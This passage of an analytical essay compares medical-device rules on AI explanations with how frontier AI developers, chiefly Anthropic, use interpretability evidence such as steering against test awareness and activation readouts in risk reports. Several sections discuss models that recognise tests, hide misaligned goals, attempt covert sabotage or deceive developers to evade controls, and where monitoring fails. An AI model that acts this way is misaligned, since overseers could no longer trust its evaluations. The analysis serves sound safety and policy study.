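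For software that might qualify for the exclusion, the FDA recommends a plain-language account of the method, the data behind it and the results of clinical studies. Clinicians should be able to judge whether the data represent their own patients. The software should also flag missing or unexpected information about the patient. The FDA thinks it helps if clinicians can see how the software applied its logic to that patient.

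Most of this is evidence about how the software was built and how well it works. A clinician can compare a recommendation with a published guideline, or notice that the developers tested the software only on younger patients. Neither check requires seeing a network's internal computation. But when a neural network makes the recommendation, a clinician may be able to review the study results but not the reasons for a particular answer. The FDA lists machine learning among the acceptable methods and allows alternative ways of meeting the condition, so it is unclear how much of the reasoning a clinician must be able to follow.

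The January changes may help language models that work from written radiology reports. But in *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*, Bill Lotter, a researcher at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute, said he expected little effect on traditional radiology AI because the FDA still regulates software that analyses images directly.

Regulators have not yet settled the rules for devices built on generative AI, which includes language models. The FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, in August 2026, but its page for the paper describes it as neither guidance nor a proposal to change policy. A summary by the law firm Covington, *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), concludes that the FDA does not intend to create a separate standard of evidence.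 Manufacturers would still rely on performance testing, clinical validation and monitoring.

One idea in the paper is that developers of general-purpose models could voluntarily file information about a model with the FDA, for example as a model card, and device manufacturers could then refer to it. Findings about the model's internals could reach the FDA this way, but the manufacturer would still have to evaluate the finished device.

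### How IDx-DR was authorised

IDx-DR examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, damage to blood vessels that can lead to blindness. Its manufacturer applied through the De Novo route, for new types of device with low or moderate risk. The FDA granted the request on 11 April 2018, according to RegDataLab's *510(k) DEN180001*. IDx-DR was the first AI system the agency had authorised to give a screening result without a clinician interpreting the images.

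The main evidence was a trial at ten primary care sites in the US. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues reported it in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (2018). They enrolled 900 people with diabetes and could fully analyse the results of 819. Staff with no experience of photographing eyes took the pictures after a few hours' training. An independent reading centre established who had more than mild retinopathy, using better images than the AI received.

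| IDx-DR's result | More than mild retinopathy | Mild or none |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 173 | 65 |
| Negative | 25 | 556 |

The system detected 173 of 198 cases, a sensitivity of 87.4%, and correctly cleared 556 of 621 people without the disease, a specificity of 89.5%. The researchers had recruited extra people who were likely to have the disease. After adjusting for this, they reported a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%. Both were above the targets they had set before the trial, 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity.

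These figures allow a clinic to calculate what a negative result is worth. Suppose 10% of its patients have more than mild retinopathy. With the unadjusted rates, the chance that a patient with a negative result has the disease is

$$\frac{0.10\times0.126}{0.10\times0.126+0.90\times0.895}\approx 1.5\%$$

The same calculation applies to a model audit that finds nothing, but the trial measured the detection rate on real patients with naturally occurring disease, while auditors have to estimate theirs from faults they planted themselves.

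Explanation played little part in the authorisation of IDx-DR, whose output is a recommendation either to refer the patient to an eye specialist or to repeat the test in a year. Its design is medically sensible, with separate detectors for signs such as bleeding and tiny bulges in blood vessels. That may have made its developers more confident, and it gives engineers somewhere to look when the system fails. But in the trial, a missed case would have counted against the system whatever the detectors had found.

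The FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for IDx-DR* (2018) created a device class for software that evaluates images of the eye for diagnostic screening. The rules for this class require manufacturers to describe the algorithm, test its clinical performance, train its users and test whether the training works. They don't require an explanation of individual results.

The trial measured whether IDx-DR agreed with the reading centre, but did not test whether its use prevented blindness. Many other AI devices reach the US market with less evidence, because a manufacturer can often get clearance by showing that a product is substantially equivalent to an existing one.

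### Explanations in European law

The European Union's AI Act gives explanations a larger role. It classes an AI system as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and if device law requires an outside body to assess it. Most diagnostic software falls into this group. The manufacturer has to comply with both laws, but can combine the paperwork and have a single assessment. Device law already requires a clinical evaluation, so the AI Act's rules on explanation add to the performance evidence instead of replacing it.

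Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for its users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's accuracy and, "where applicable", its ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output. Like the FDA's "when available", this phrase lets a manufacturer sell a system that doesn't explain individual results.

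Under Article 14, the people overseeing a system must be able to interpret its output correctly, taking account of any interpretation tools, to override the system, and to remain aware of automation bias. Heatmaps could help them interpret the output but make it harder to stay aware of automation bias. The Act doesn't specify how to weigh that benefit against that risk, and neither article requires a test of whether an explanation is faithful.

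Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in some decisions about them, and of the main elements of those decisions. It covers the uses listed in Annex III, such as pricing health insurance and triaging emergency patients. A system that is high-risk only because it is a medical device is not on that list. A patient could therefore use Article 86 to ask how AI contributed to the price of their health insurance, but not why a model classified their X-ray as showing pneumonia.

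In 2026, the EU postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices. The European Commission has also proposed moving medical devices to a different part of the Act, where Articles 13 and 14 would no longer apply to them directly.

The EU's data protection law comes closer to requiring faithfulness. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of a woman who was refused a phone contract after an automated credit check. It held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. An explanation that was only plausible would not satisfy this, nor would a complicated formula she could not understand. But the right covers only fully automated decisions, so it usually wouldn't apply when a doctor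 makes the diagnosis with AI advice.

### Whether validation can replace explanation

*The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) supports the emphasis on performance, arguing that current methods can't tell a doctor whether to trust a model's answer about one patient. A heatmap may highlight part of a lung, but it doesn't show which feature there influenced the answer. The model might have responded to signs of pneumonia, the outline of the heart, or a texture produced by the scanner. The doctor has to guess, and will tend to assume it was the feature a doctor would have used.

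They therefore want hospitals to rely on thorough validation, including tests on patients from other places. London made a related argument in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood how it worked, because they had good evidence that it was effective. London argued that requiring AI to provide explanations would hold it to a higher standard than other treatments.

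One reply to this argument concerns consent. In *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare* (2020), Amann, Blasimme and colleagues argue that leaving out explainability threatens core ethical values in medicine, including patients' ability to make informed choices. That seems right if it means patients should know that AI is involved, what it is for and how often it is wrong, but it is less clear that they need to know which pixels mattered. An unfaithful heatmap could even make their consent less informed by giving them a false account of how the AI reached its result.

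Another reply is that patients and doctors need grounds for contesting a diagnosis. Ploug and Holm (2020), in *The four dimensions of contestable AI diagnostics*, propose that patients should be able to find out what data the system used, what biases it may have, how well it performs and how it shares the work with health professionals. A patient could challenge a diagnosis by showing that the system used an out-of-date scan, or that it performs poorly for people of their age. A hospital could provide all this information without examining the network's internal workings, so the need to contest diagnoses is a better argument for transparency about the system than for heatmaps.

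The strongest reply is that explanations help people find errors. Validation may miss a shortcut, such as a patient's sex, that also works at the test hospitals. Explanations can suggest what else to examine. They can also show what to fix after validation finds a problem, as when the marker swaps confirmed what the COVID-19 models relied on.

Ghassemi and colleagues accept much of this. They think explanations can help developers and auditors investigate a model, but object to using them as reassurance about individual patients. The two sides therefore disagree less than the paper's title suggests. Ghassemi and colleagues seem right about reassurance, because clinicians in experiments often followed wrong advice despite an explanation. But a hospital that relied only on validation would lose a useful way to find out why a model failed.

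### The rules for frontier models

Three sets of rules apply to the developers of frontier models. The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act, whose duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027.

| Rules | What the largest developers must do | Evidence from inside the model | Standard for such evidence |
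|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Assess severe risks and send a report on each model to the EU's AI Office | Optional | General standards for evaluations, none specific to interpretability |
| SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and summaries of risk assessments | Optional | None specific to interpretability |
| RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents | Optional | None specific to interpretability |

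The Code comes closest to asking for explanations. It lists a lack of explainability or transparency among the possible sources of risk for developers to consider. Its examples of evaluation methods include benchmarks, attempts to make the model misbehave, and models deliberately trained to have a particular fault. It also mentions making a model's written reasoning transparent as an emerging safety measure, but that reasoning is part of the model's output and may not match the computation behind it.

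Developers who sign the Code agree to carry out evaluations with scientific rigour. The results should reflect what happened in the test rather than a flaw in the method, be informative about behaviour outside the test, and be reproducible by others. If the AI Office applied these standards to a circuit, a developer might have to compare it with random circuits, try it on new kinds of prompt, and report whether a second search found the same components. But the Code doesn't specify these checks, and a developer could interpret the standards much more loosely.

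It also requires the developer's report to include at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs for each relevant evaluation, so that readers can see ordinary results as well as the ones the developer would have picked. This rule would be easy to adapt to attribution graphs, and it would be valuable there because five random graphs would usually include some that explained very little.

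SB 53 lets developers choose how to assess catastrophic risk, so a developer could use circuit analysis, probes or neither. The developer's framework must describe how it assesses this risk, and the developer must also state how far outside evaluators took part. The law defines catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

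The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. A company might break this rule if it wrote that its SAE ruled out hidden goals when it knew the SAE had missed planted faults, but probably not if it honestly overestimated the SAE. The rule therefore discourages deception but does little to stop researchers from believing a plausible but wrong explanation, which is the more likely problem.

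The bill that New York legislators passed in June 2025 required developers to record their tests in enough detail for others to replicate them. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California for incidents that pose no immediate danger to life.

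Regulators could leave interpretability optional and still ask any company that relies on it to report the method's known failure rate, or to say that nobody has measured one. Legislators have good reasons not to require interpretability itself yet. The methods change quickly, and a law written around SAEs in 2024 might already look dated now that some researchers prefer to study neurons. A requirement could also encourage companies to produce circuit diagrams just to comply. These reasons don't apply to a rule about evidence that companies choose to publish.

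### Trials and rare catastrophes

Medical regulators can be relaxed about explanations because they can usually measure how well a product works in a trial. No comparable trial exists for catastrophic misbehaviour by a frontier model. Suppose a developer ran a trial the size of IDx-DR's, with 819 independent uses of a model, and saw no catastrophic failure. The developer could be 95% confident only that the failure rate was below about one in 270. If the model answered millions of questions a day, a rate just under that limit would mean thousands of catastrophic failures daily.

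A bigger trial would not solve the problem. The IDx-DR researchers knew what disease they were looking for, and a reading centre could tell them who had it. Nobody has a complete list of the ways a frontier model could cause a disaster, or a reference test for whether a model would cause one in circumstances that haven't yet arisen. A model, unlike a retina, may also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. Even if a trial that waited for disasters to happen worked, it would be unacceptable.

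Monitoring after release has a similar weakness. Covington notes that the FDA has asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before a generative AI device goes on sale in return for close monitoring afterwards. That might be reasonable if the device makes occasional mistakes that doctors can catch and correct, but it is a bad approach if the first failure could kill many people. Reports of less serious incidents would still help. SB 53, for example, requires developers to report some cases in which a model deceives them to get around their controls, even if nobody is hurt. Such cases are more common than catastrophes and may share some of their causes, although nobody knows how well they predict catastrophes.

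AI developers have no trial to rely on, so they have a stronger reason than doctors to look inside their models. A method that could reliably detect an intention to deceive might reveal a danger that ordinary testing would miss. But the lack of a trial also makes such a method harder to check. A hospital can compare heatmaps with the diagnoses that later prove correct, whereas a developer has no record of catastrophes to compare with a circuit or a probe. Developers have to use substitutes, such as planted faults and milder misbehaviour.

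## How AI developers use evidence from inside the model in safety reports

AI developers publish two main kinds of safety document. A system card describes a new model and its test results. A risk report argues that a company's models, together with their safeguards, are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic uses evidence from inside the model in both. Its most prominent results come from steering and from readouts, which translate activations into words or scores, rather than from circuits. In the risk reports, this evidence mostly adds support to conclusions based on how the model behaves.

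### Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic tested whether the model would misbehave, and the measured rate of misalignment fell to 0%. The model may have been well behaved, or it may have behaved well because it recognised the scenarios as tests.

To find out, Anthropic's researchers looked for a direction in the activations linked to recognising tests. A common way to find such a direction is to average the activations over prompts that look like tests, then subtract the average over prompts that look like ordinary use. If $v$ is the resulting direction and $h$ is an activation vector, steering replaces $h$ with

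$$h' = h - \alpha v$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. When the researchers subtracted their direction, the misalignment rate rose to about 8%.

The 0% score therefore depended on something along that direction, and no one could have learned this by reading the model's answers. Anthropic also deserves credit for publishing a result that made its own model look worse.

But the 8% doesn't estimate how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use, because developers write these scenarios to tempt a model into misbehaving and most users never create such situations. The rate also depends on $\alpha$, and a strong enough push can disrupt a model's behaviour whatever the direction represents. Researchers can check for this by pushing equally hard along random directions.

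A direction may also represent more than its label suggests. Suppose one number in the activations represents "this is a test" and another represents caution. Test prompts often contain alarming material, so they might average $(1, 0.5)$ while ordinary prompts average $(0, 0)$. The "test" direction is the difference between these averages, $(1, 0.5)$, so subtracting it also removes caution. Misbehaviour could then rise because the model became less cautious, even if recognising the test had no effect. Finding the same result with several directions derived in different ways would make this explanation less likely, since they would probably not all share the same flaw.

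Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, opens his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025) with this experiment and counts it among the cases that influenced his thinking. The researchers had a doubt about a specific result, and they could show it was justified with a simple tool, without knowing how the model recognises a test.

### The February 2026 risk report

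By February 2026, steering was a routine part of Anthropic's testing. Its *Risk Report* (2026) from that month covers several dangers, including sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model. The central worry is that the model might have "dangerous coherent misaligned goals", meaning it would consistently pursue a harmful aim across many situations and hide that aim. Anthropic makes three claims against this possibility and a fourth in support of its safeguards.

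| Claim | Main evidence from outside the model | Internal evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Models trained by current methods are unlikely to have such goals | Earlier models gave no warning signs in wide use, and training did not obviously reward such goals | A limited investigation of recent models such as Claude Opus 4.5 |
| 2. Anthropic's assessment of Opus 4.6 found no sign of such goals | Simulated scenarios, pilot use and external tests | Interpretability investigations |
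| 3. Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment | Mistakes on complex tasks, weak performance at covert sabotage, and audits of models with planted faults | Steering against test recognition, and several person-weeks of open-ended investigation |
| 4. Opus 4.6 has limited ability to reason without writing its reasoning down | Tests with the written reasoning removed or replaced | None cited |

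Anthropic does not consider any one of the claims sufficient. It says it doesn't understand its models' internal states well enough to draw definitive conclusions from them, and compares its position to that of neuroscientists, who can't yet rule out that a person is lying.

For claim 1, Anthropic uses internal evidence where behavioural evidence is weakest. It considers the possibility that a model has decided it can't risk getting caught and so does nothing suspicious for months, even after release. A clean record would not count against this. Anthropic mainly argues that a model would be very unlikely to become this careful without earlier, clumsier failures. It adds that it is "further reassured" by its limited internal investigations of recent models.

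The open-ended investigation under claim 3 is the closest thing in the report to a general search for hidden goals. Interpretability researchers examined the model by hand and with partly automated tools. Anthropic thinks it "likely, though not certain" that they would have caught misaligned goals active in a broad variety of contexts. It does not think they would have caught misalignment that appears only in contexts they didn't study.

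This is an unusually clear statement of what a search might miss, but Anthropic doesn't put a number on "likely". The planted-fault results in the same report can't be used to estimate one, because they mostly concern automated audits of behaviour. The value of a clean result depends heavily on that number. If the other evidence left a 2% chance of broad, hidden goals, a clean result from an investigation with no false alarms would lower it to 0.6% at a detection rate of 70%, but only to 1.6% at a rate of 20%.

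Without the open-ended investigation, the argument would therefore be weaker, but Anthropic would still have its experience with earlier models, its behavioural tests and its evidence that Opus 4.6 makes too many mistakes to keep a secret reliably. It would probably still have rated the sabotage risk "very low but not negligible". The investigation made little difference to the argument about misalignment confined to a few contexts.

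Steering seems harder to do without, because it lets researchers see what happens when they suppress a model's recognition that it is being tested. Anthropic describes this recognition as the biggest challenge for its assessments, since a model that reliably spots tests could behave unrepresentatively in all of them. The company ran most of its important tests both with and without steering, using directions from several sources. It also made tests more realistic, for example by giving the model the same tools and instructions as it has in daily use, but this only makes recognition less likely. In addition, it relied heavily on data from real pilot use.

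Steering is only indirect evidence that the model lacks a hidden goal. It gives researchers more reason to believe the behavioural tests, which provide most of the evidence about goals.

### The updates of April and August 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic gave a small group of customers access to Claude Mythos Preview, a considerably more capable model. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rates its risk as very low but higher than that of earlier models. The update repeats that Anthropic was "further reassured" by internal investigations, but only about earlier models. Anthropic also gives less weight than before to its experience with those models, because the jump in capability was larger than between previous releases. Reassurance about the insides of Opus 4.5 should presumably carry less weight for the same reason.

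The update bases its judgement of the model's alignment on an alignment audit, pilot use, checks on training, experience with earlier models, and tests of covert abilities. It does not list interpretability as a separate source, although interpretability may contribute to the audit.

Anthropic's system card for the model includes a section of white-box analyses, which use a model's weights or activations. According to *Section 4b*, a set of notes on the card, an automated pipeline identified SAE features for concepts such as deception, distress and test awareness, then periodically sampled transcripts from the later stages of training. This can direct researchers to transcripts they would otherwise never have read. But a feature labelled "deception" may also respond to stories about liars, so someone still has to read the transcript to find out whether the model deceived anyone.

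The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers Claude Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable internal model that the company calls Model 2. Its argument about misalignment has eight claims. Five of them deal with different kinds of misalignment and the chance of preventing harm from each:

| Kind of misalignment | Claim about the danger | Claim about preventing catastrophic harm |
|---|---|---|
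| Known | Expected harm is low (claim 2) | Likely (claim 5) |
| Unknown, severe and present in most situations | Very unlikely to exist (claim 3) | Somewhat likely (claim 6) |
| Unknown, severe and limited to some contexts | Expected harm is low (claim 4) | Likely (claim 5) |

Claim 1 is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, the abilities they would need to undermine Anthropic's oversight on purpose. Claim 7 is that Anthropic has considered the right routes to catastrophe, and claim 8 is that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low.

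The case against unknown misalignment across most situations depends mainly on claim 3, because Anthropic is less confident about preventing harm from it. Claim 3 has four supporting claims:

- Experience with earlier models suggests that such misalignment is unlikely.
- Attempts to produce misaligned models on purpose suggest that it is somewhat unlikely.
- The particular training that these models received is somewhat unlikely to have produced it.
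- The alignment assessment makes it unlikely.

"Very unlikely" is thus a stronger conclusion than any of the four pieces of evidence supports on its own. Combining several pieces of moderate evidence can justify a stronger conclusion, provided they don't all fail for the same reason. At least two of these could, because if the models had strong covert capabilities, a clean record in use and a clean assessment would both be much weaker evidence. The first limitation Anthropic lists is that models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes.

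Internal evidence is valuable here because a model may have less control over its activations than over its visible behaviour. In an invented example, 200 of 10,000 models are misaligned in most situations, and 180 of these hide it badly while 20 hide it well. A behavioural assessment catches 95% of the first group and none of the second, so it misses 9 and 20, or 29 in total. Adding a second, independent assessment of the same kind would reduce the total only to about 20. Adding an internal method that caught half of each group would reduce it to 14 or 15.

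This assumes that the internal method catches models that hide problems well as often as it catches those that hide them poorly, which researchers have not established for real models. Still, a mediocre internal method can add more than another excellent behavioural test if it fails for different reasons than the behavioural tests already in use.

None of the August report's headings mentions interpretability, which would fit most naturally in the alignment assessment, the last of the four supports. Anthropic's overall rating for misalignment changed in August from "very low" to "low" because of how models had behaved rather than anything Anthropic found inside a model. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) attributes the change to recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic gives the same explanation in a later system card, where it says that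 disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests had increased its uncertainty.

### How readouts turn activations into words

Later in 2026, Anthropic's system cards began to report how often a model's internal state appeared to influence its choices. This requires reading the model's activations, which investigators can do in several ways. An SAE lists active features with labels, a natural language autoencoder produces a few paragraphs describing the activation, and a lens converts the activation directly into scores for words.

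The simplest lens takes an activation $h$ from the middle of a language model and treats it as if it came from the last layer. The model multiplies its final activations by a matrix $U$ to get word scores, so the lens computes $Uh$. This works badly if the later layers change the activation a lot.

The Jacobian lens takes its name from the Jacobian, a matrix of derivatives that describes how small changes in one set of numbers affect another set. In outline, such a lens uses the derivatives of the final activations with respect to the earlier one to stand in for the layers that remain:

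$$\text{word scores} \approx U J h, \qquad J = \frac{\partial h_{\text{final}}}{\partial h}$$

If "test" gets a high score, the activation pushes the model towards writing "test" or something like it, even if the model never writes the word. The method is related to the gradient heatmap, which also replaces a complicated network with a weighted sum.

Like a gradient map, a lens that uses the derivative for a single prompt shows nothing where the network's response is flat. Averaging the derivative over many prompts can cause the opposite error. Suppose the remaining layers turn an activation of strength $h$ into a tendency to write "test" equal to $\mathrm{ReLU}(h - 2)$, and $h$ is above 2 on half of the prompts. The average derivative is 0.5, so the lens gives "test" a score of 0.5 even on a prompt where $h$ is 1 and the activation has no effect on the output. The averaged lens shows the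 activation's average effect across prompts, which may differ from its effect on a particular prompt.

Readouts in words may also leave out most of the computation. In July 2026 Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Its summary, as listed in RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, describes a small, privileged set of representations that Claude can report on and reason with, on top of a much larger volume of automatic processing. If that is right, a readout that captures the small set could be very useful for detecting deliberate planning, which needs representations the model can reason with, but less useful for detecting a bad habit in the automatic processing.

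### Test awareness in Claude Mythos 5.2

The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, from November 2026, applies readouts to transcripts from Anthropic's automated behavioural audit. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript, and a judge model then scores it from 1 to 10 on several dimensions. A score of 1 means the state does not appear in the readouts. Scores from 2 to 5 mean the evidence is weak, or the state is present but unconnected to anything the model does. Scores of 6 or higher mean the readouts tie the state to a specific choice or action by the model.

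One dimension covers test awareness. A high score means that the model's activations represent the scenario as a test and that this affected an important choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or higher on 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5, all earlier models.

This scale improves on counting how often a "test" feature is active, because it requires a connection to behaviour. An investigator can make that connection by reading the readouts or by experiment, but experiment gives stronger evidence. If references to a test appear in the readouts just before the model refuses a request, the model may have refused because it was aware of the test or because the request was harmful. Suppressing that awareness and rerunning the scenario would help distinguish these explanations.

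The investigator also has the transcript, which may contain obvious signs of a test. A language model or a person who reads a contrived scenario could expect to find test awareness and interpret vague readouts as evidence of it. Anthropic could measure this effect by giving the investigator readouts from an unrelated transcript and checking how often the judge still gives a 6.

Such errors would affect comparisons between models as well as the headline figure. Suppose the pipeline detects 80% of the transcripts in which awareness shaped a choice, and wrongly flags 20% of the others. If $t$ is the true share, the reported share is

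$$0.8t + 0.2(1 - t)$$

A reported 43% would then mean a true share of about 38%, and a reported 32% would mean a true share of 20%. The increase from Opus 5 to Mythos 5.2 would be 18 points instead of 11. Alternatively, if the newer model's activations were easier to put into words, the pipeline might flag them more often even if the way the model makes its choices hadn't changed.

The main published criticism of the figure comes from the LessWrong contributor cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. While crediting Anthropic with making a serious effort to measure test awareness and admitting that it affects confidence in the model's safety, cheema argues that confusing wording and incomplete results leave it surprisingly unclear how common the awareness is. The other objection is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness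 changes the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

The second objection seems more serious. Suppose an audit finds misconduct in 2% of transcripts, all of them among the 57% in which test awareness played no part. If, without test awareness, the model would have misbehaved at the same rate in the other 43%, the true rate is 2/57, or 3.5%. If it would have misbehaved in all of them, the true rate is 45%. That extreme is very unlikely, but the 43% figure can't rule it out, because it measures only how many transcripts are in doubt, not how bad they would have been.

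It also isn't obvious whether a model behaves better or worse when it recognises a test. Gravity7's *The Evaluative Other*, an essay on how models respond to judgement, contrasts two findings. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research found that a model's reasoning about being in an evaluation reduced its covert actions. In 2026, Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers found that Gemini did not reliably behave better when it recognised that a scenario was artificial. It took more unethical actions if it thought the scenario was a puzzle or a hacking exercise. An audit could therefore make such a model seem more dangerous than it is.

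Anthropic could fill the gap by building on its earlier work. It could take the transcripts that scored 6 or higher, suppress the test direction, rerun the scenarios and publish how much misconduct rose or fell. The Sonnet 4.5 experiment measured a rise in misconduct from 0% to about 8%. Despite the experiment's problems, that figure is easier to use in a risk assessment than the share of transcripts in which awareness played some part.

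### What other developers publish

Other leading developers make less use of internal evidence in their published safety documents. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published on 3 December 2026, divides the subject into fixed tests for known risks, observation of models during training and use, and adversarial auditing. Like Anthropic, OpenAI discusses test awareness as a problem for the fixed tests. None of the document's headings refers to evidence from activations or weights, though an adversarial audit could use such evidence.

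Google DeepMind has a large interpretability team, and its finding about Gemini shows that the team works on the same problem of how to interpret a safety test. The essay's example comes from Gemini's written reasoning, in which the model describes a blackmail scenario as a classic puzzle. Written reasoning is easier to publish and check than a readout from inside the model, but a model can also more easily leave something out of it. In the February report, Anthropic had little confidence that any leading model's written reasoning is complete and accurate.

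Each company chooses its own methods for gathering evidence from inside the model, and the laws on frontier models don't require it. Readers therefore can't compare companies on this evidence the way they can compare benchmark scores. Anthropic's documents receive more criticism on this subject partly because they include more of this evidence.

### What outside reviewers could check

Anthropic has given outside reviewers access to some of its evidence, mainly through METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR (2026) reviewed a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, which makes much the same argument as the February risk report. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted version and other private material. For its full review of March 2026, METR also used the system card, external research and its own measurements of the model's capabilities. METR could therefore judge whether the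 argument was sound and whether the redactions hid anything important, but reading an unredacted description of an interpretability result is not the same as reproducing the result.

METR's reviews of later models instead concerned the models' ability to do AI research. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten business days of access through an API, the interface that outside programmers use, and could see the model's written reasoning. Anthropic also provided scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. For Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) again used an API and information from Anthropic. An ordinary API returns text but not activations, so a reviewer with this kind of access could not rerun a steering experiment or recalculate the 43%.

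The review most relevant to hidden misalignment had the narrowest access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR using only Anthropic's internal version of the August report, and they call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part. It made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions during Anthropic's review. METR expects different terms in future because Anthropic has announced broader access for independent evaluators.

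A reviewer in this position can find a gap in the reasoning, such as two supporting claims that depend on the same assumption. The reviewer would find it much harder to discover that a steering direction also suppresses caution, or that mismatched readouts receive a 6 from the judge. To discover problems like these, the reviewer would need to choose some of the experiments. A few experiments chosen by an outsider would be worth more than many chosen by the company, and Anthropic's staff could run them on Anthropic's computers to protect the weights.

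Commentators have only the public versions. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes long analyses of new system cards, was at first sceptical of the risk reports but came to value them. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, he calls the August report a moderately positive update, provided that Anthropic is not leaving out the worst. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he tentatively agrees that the misalignment risk remains low, but complains that the company gathers a lot of data and then decides by "vibes". This is a little harsh on the August report, which sets out its claims in some detail, but he has a point about the final decision, because neither the claims nor the internal evidence come with numbers that would turn them into a rating.

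### How much weight internal evidence can bear

Researchers disagree about whether the field should aim for stronger evidence or improve the modest evidence it already has. In two blog posts from December 2025, published before his talk, Nanda explained why his team at Google DeepMind had turned to what he calls a more pragmatic vision. The team now tests its work on proxy tasks, which are measurable problems in today's models that stand in for important safety problems. For example, a team might ask whether a tool can show that a model's ability to recognise tests is hiding misconduct, and count the tool as useful only if the measured behaviour changes. Proxy tasks let researchers find out when a method has failed, which users of heatmaps had no way to do for years.

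Anthropic's interpretability team moved in a similar direction a year later, with the change of priorities that Lindsey announced. Researchers don't need a complete account of the model to detect misbehaviour that its written reasoning doesn't reveal, or to trace the causes of known misbehaviour. Both tasks can go wrong, but researchers can compare the results with something, such as an incident that really happened.

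Practical tools mostly help researchers answer questions they have already thought to ask. The researchers who steered Sonnet 4.5 already suspected that it recognised tests. A direction for test recognition would not reveal a secret loyalty to a company or a country. To argue that a model has no dangerous mechanism of any kind, researchers would need something closer to a full account of how it works.

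Some researchers still want a kind of assurance that the practical methods don't offer. The Alignment Research Center hopes to calculate the risk of catastrophe from a model's weights. At Goodfire, Cammarata and others argue that individual neurons are mostly understandable, which would make it more realistic to reverse-engineer a whole model. Neither programme has produced evidence that a developer could put in a risk report today, though that doesn't make them mistaken to pursue this assurance.

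The types of evidence in Anthropic's documents already reflect the practical approach:

| Document | Internal evidence | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card (2025) | Misalignment with and without a test-recognition direction | Steering |
| Risk report, February 2026 | Important tests with and without steering, plus an open-ended investigation | Steering and a mixture of tools |
| Claude Mythos Preview system card, April 2026 | SAE features for deception and other concepts, applied to training transcripts | Readout |
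| Claude Mythos 5.2 system card, November 2026 | Judge's scores for internal states that shaped a choice | Readout |

None of these results is a circuit. Researchers may have traced circuits during the open-ended investigation, but the risk report's argument doesn't depend on any particular one. The problem that thousands of circuits can fit the same behaviour therefore matters less for these documents than the problems with labels, readouts and strong interventions. Probes are also less prominent, although a direction for test recognition is close to a probe, since researchers could use the same direction to classify prompts or to steer the model.

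Developers will probably need to rely more on evidence from inside the model. In February, Anthropic could cite Opus 4.6's mistakes with dates and accidental file deletions as signs that it was too unreliable to keep a secret across thousands of conversations. That argument weakens as models become more capable, and so does the behavioural evidence that depends on a model being unable to hide its goals.
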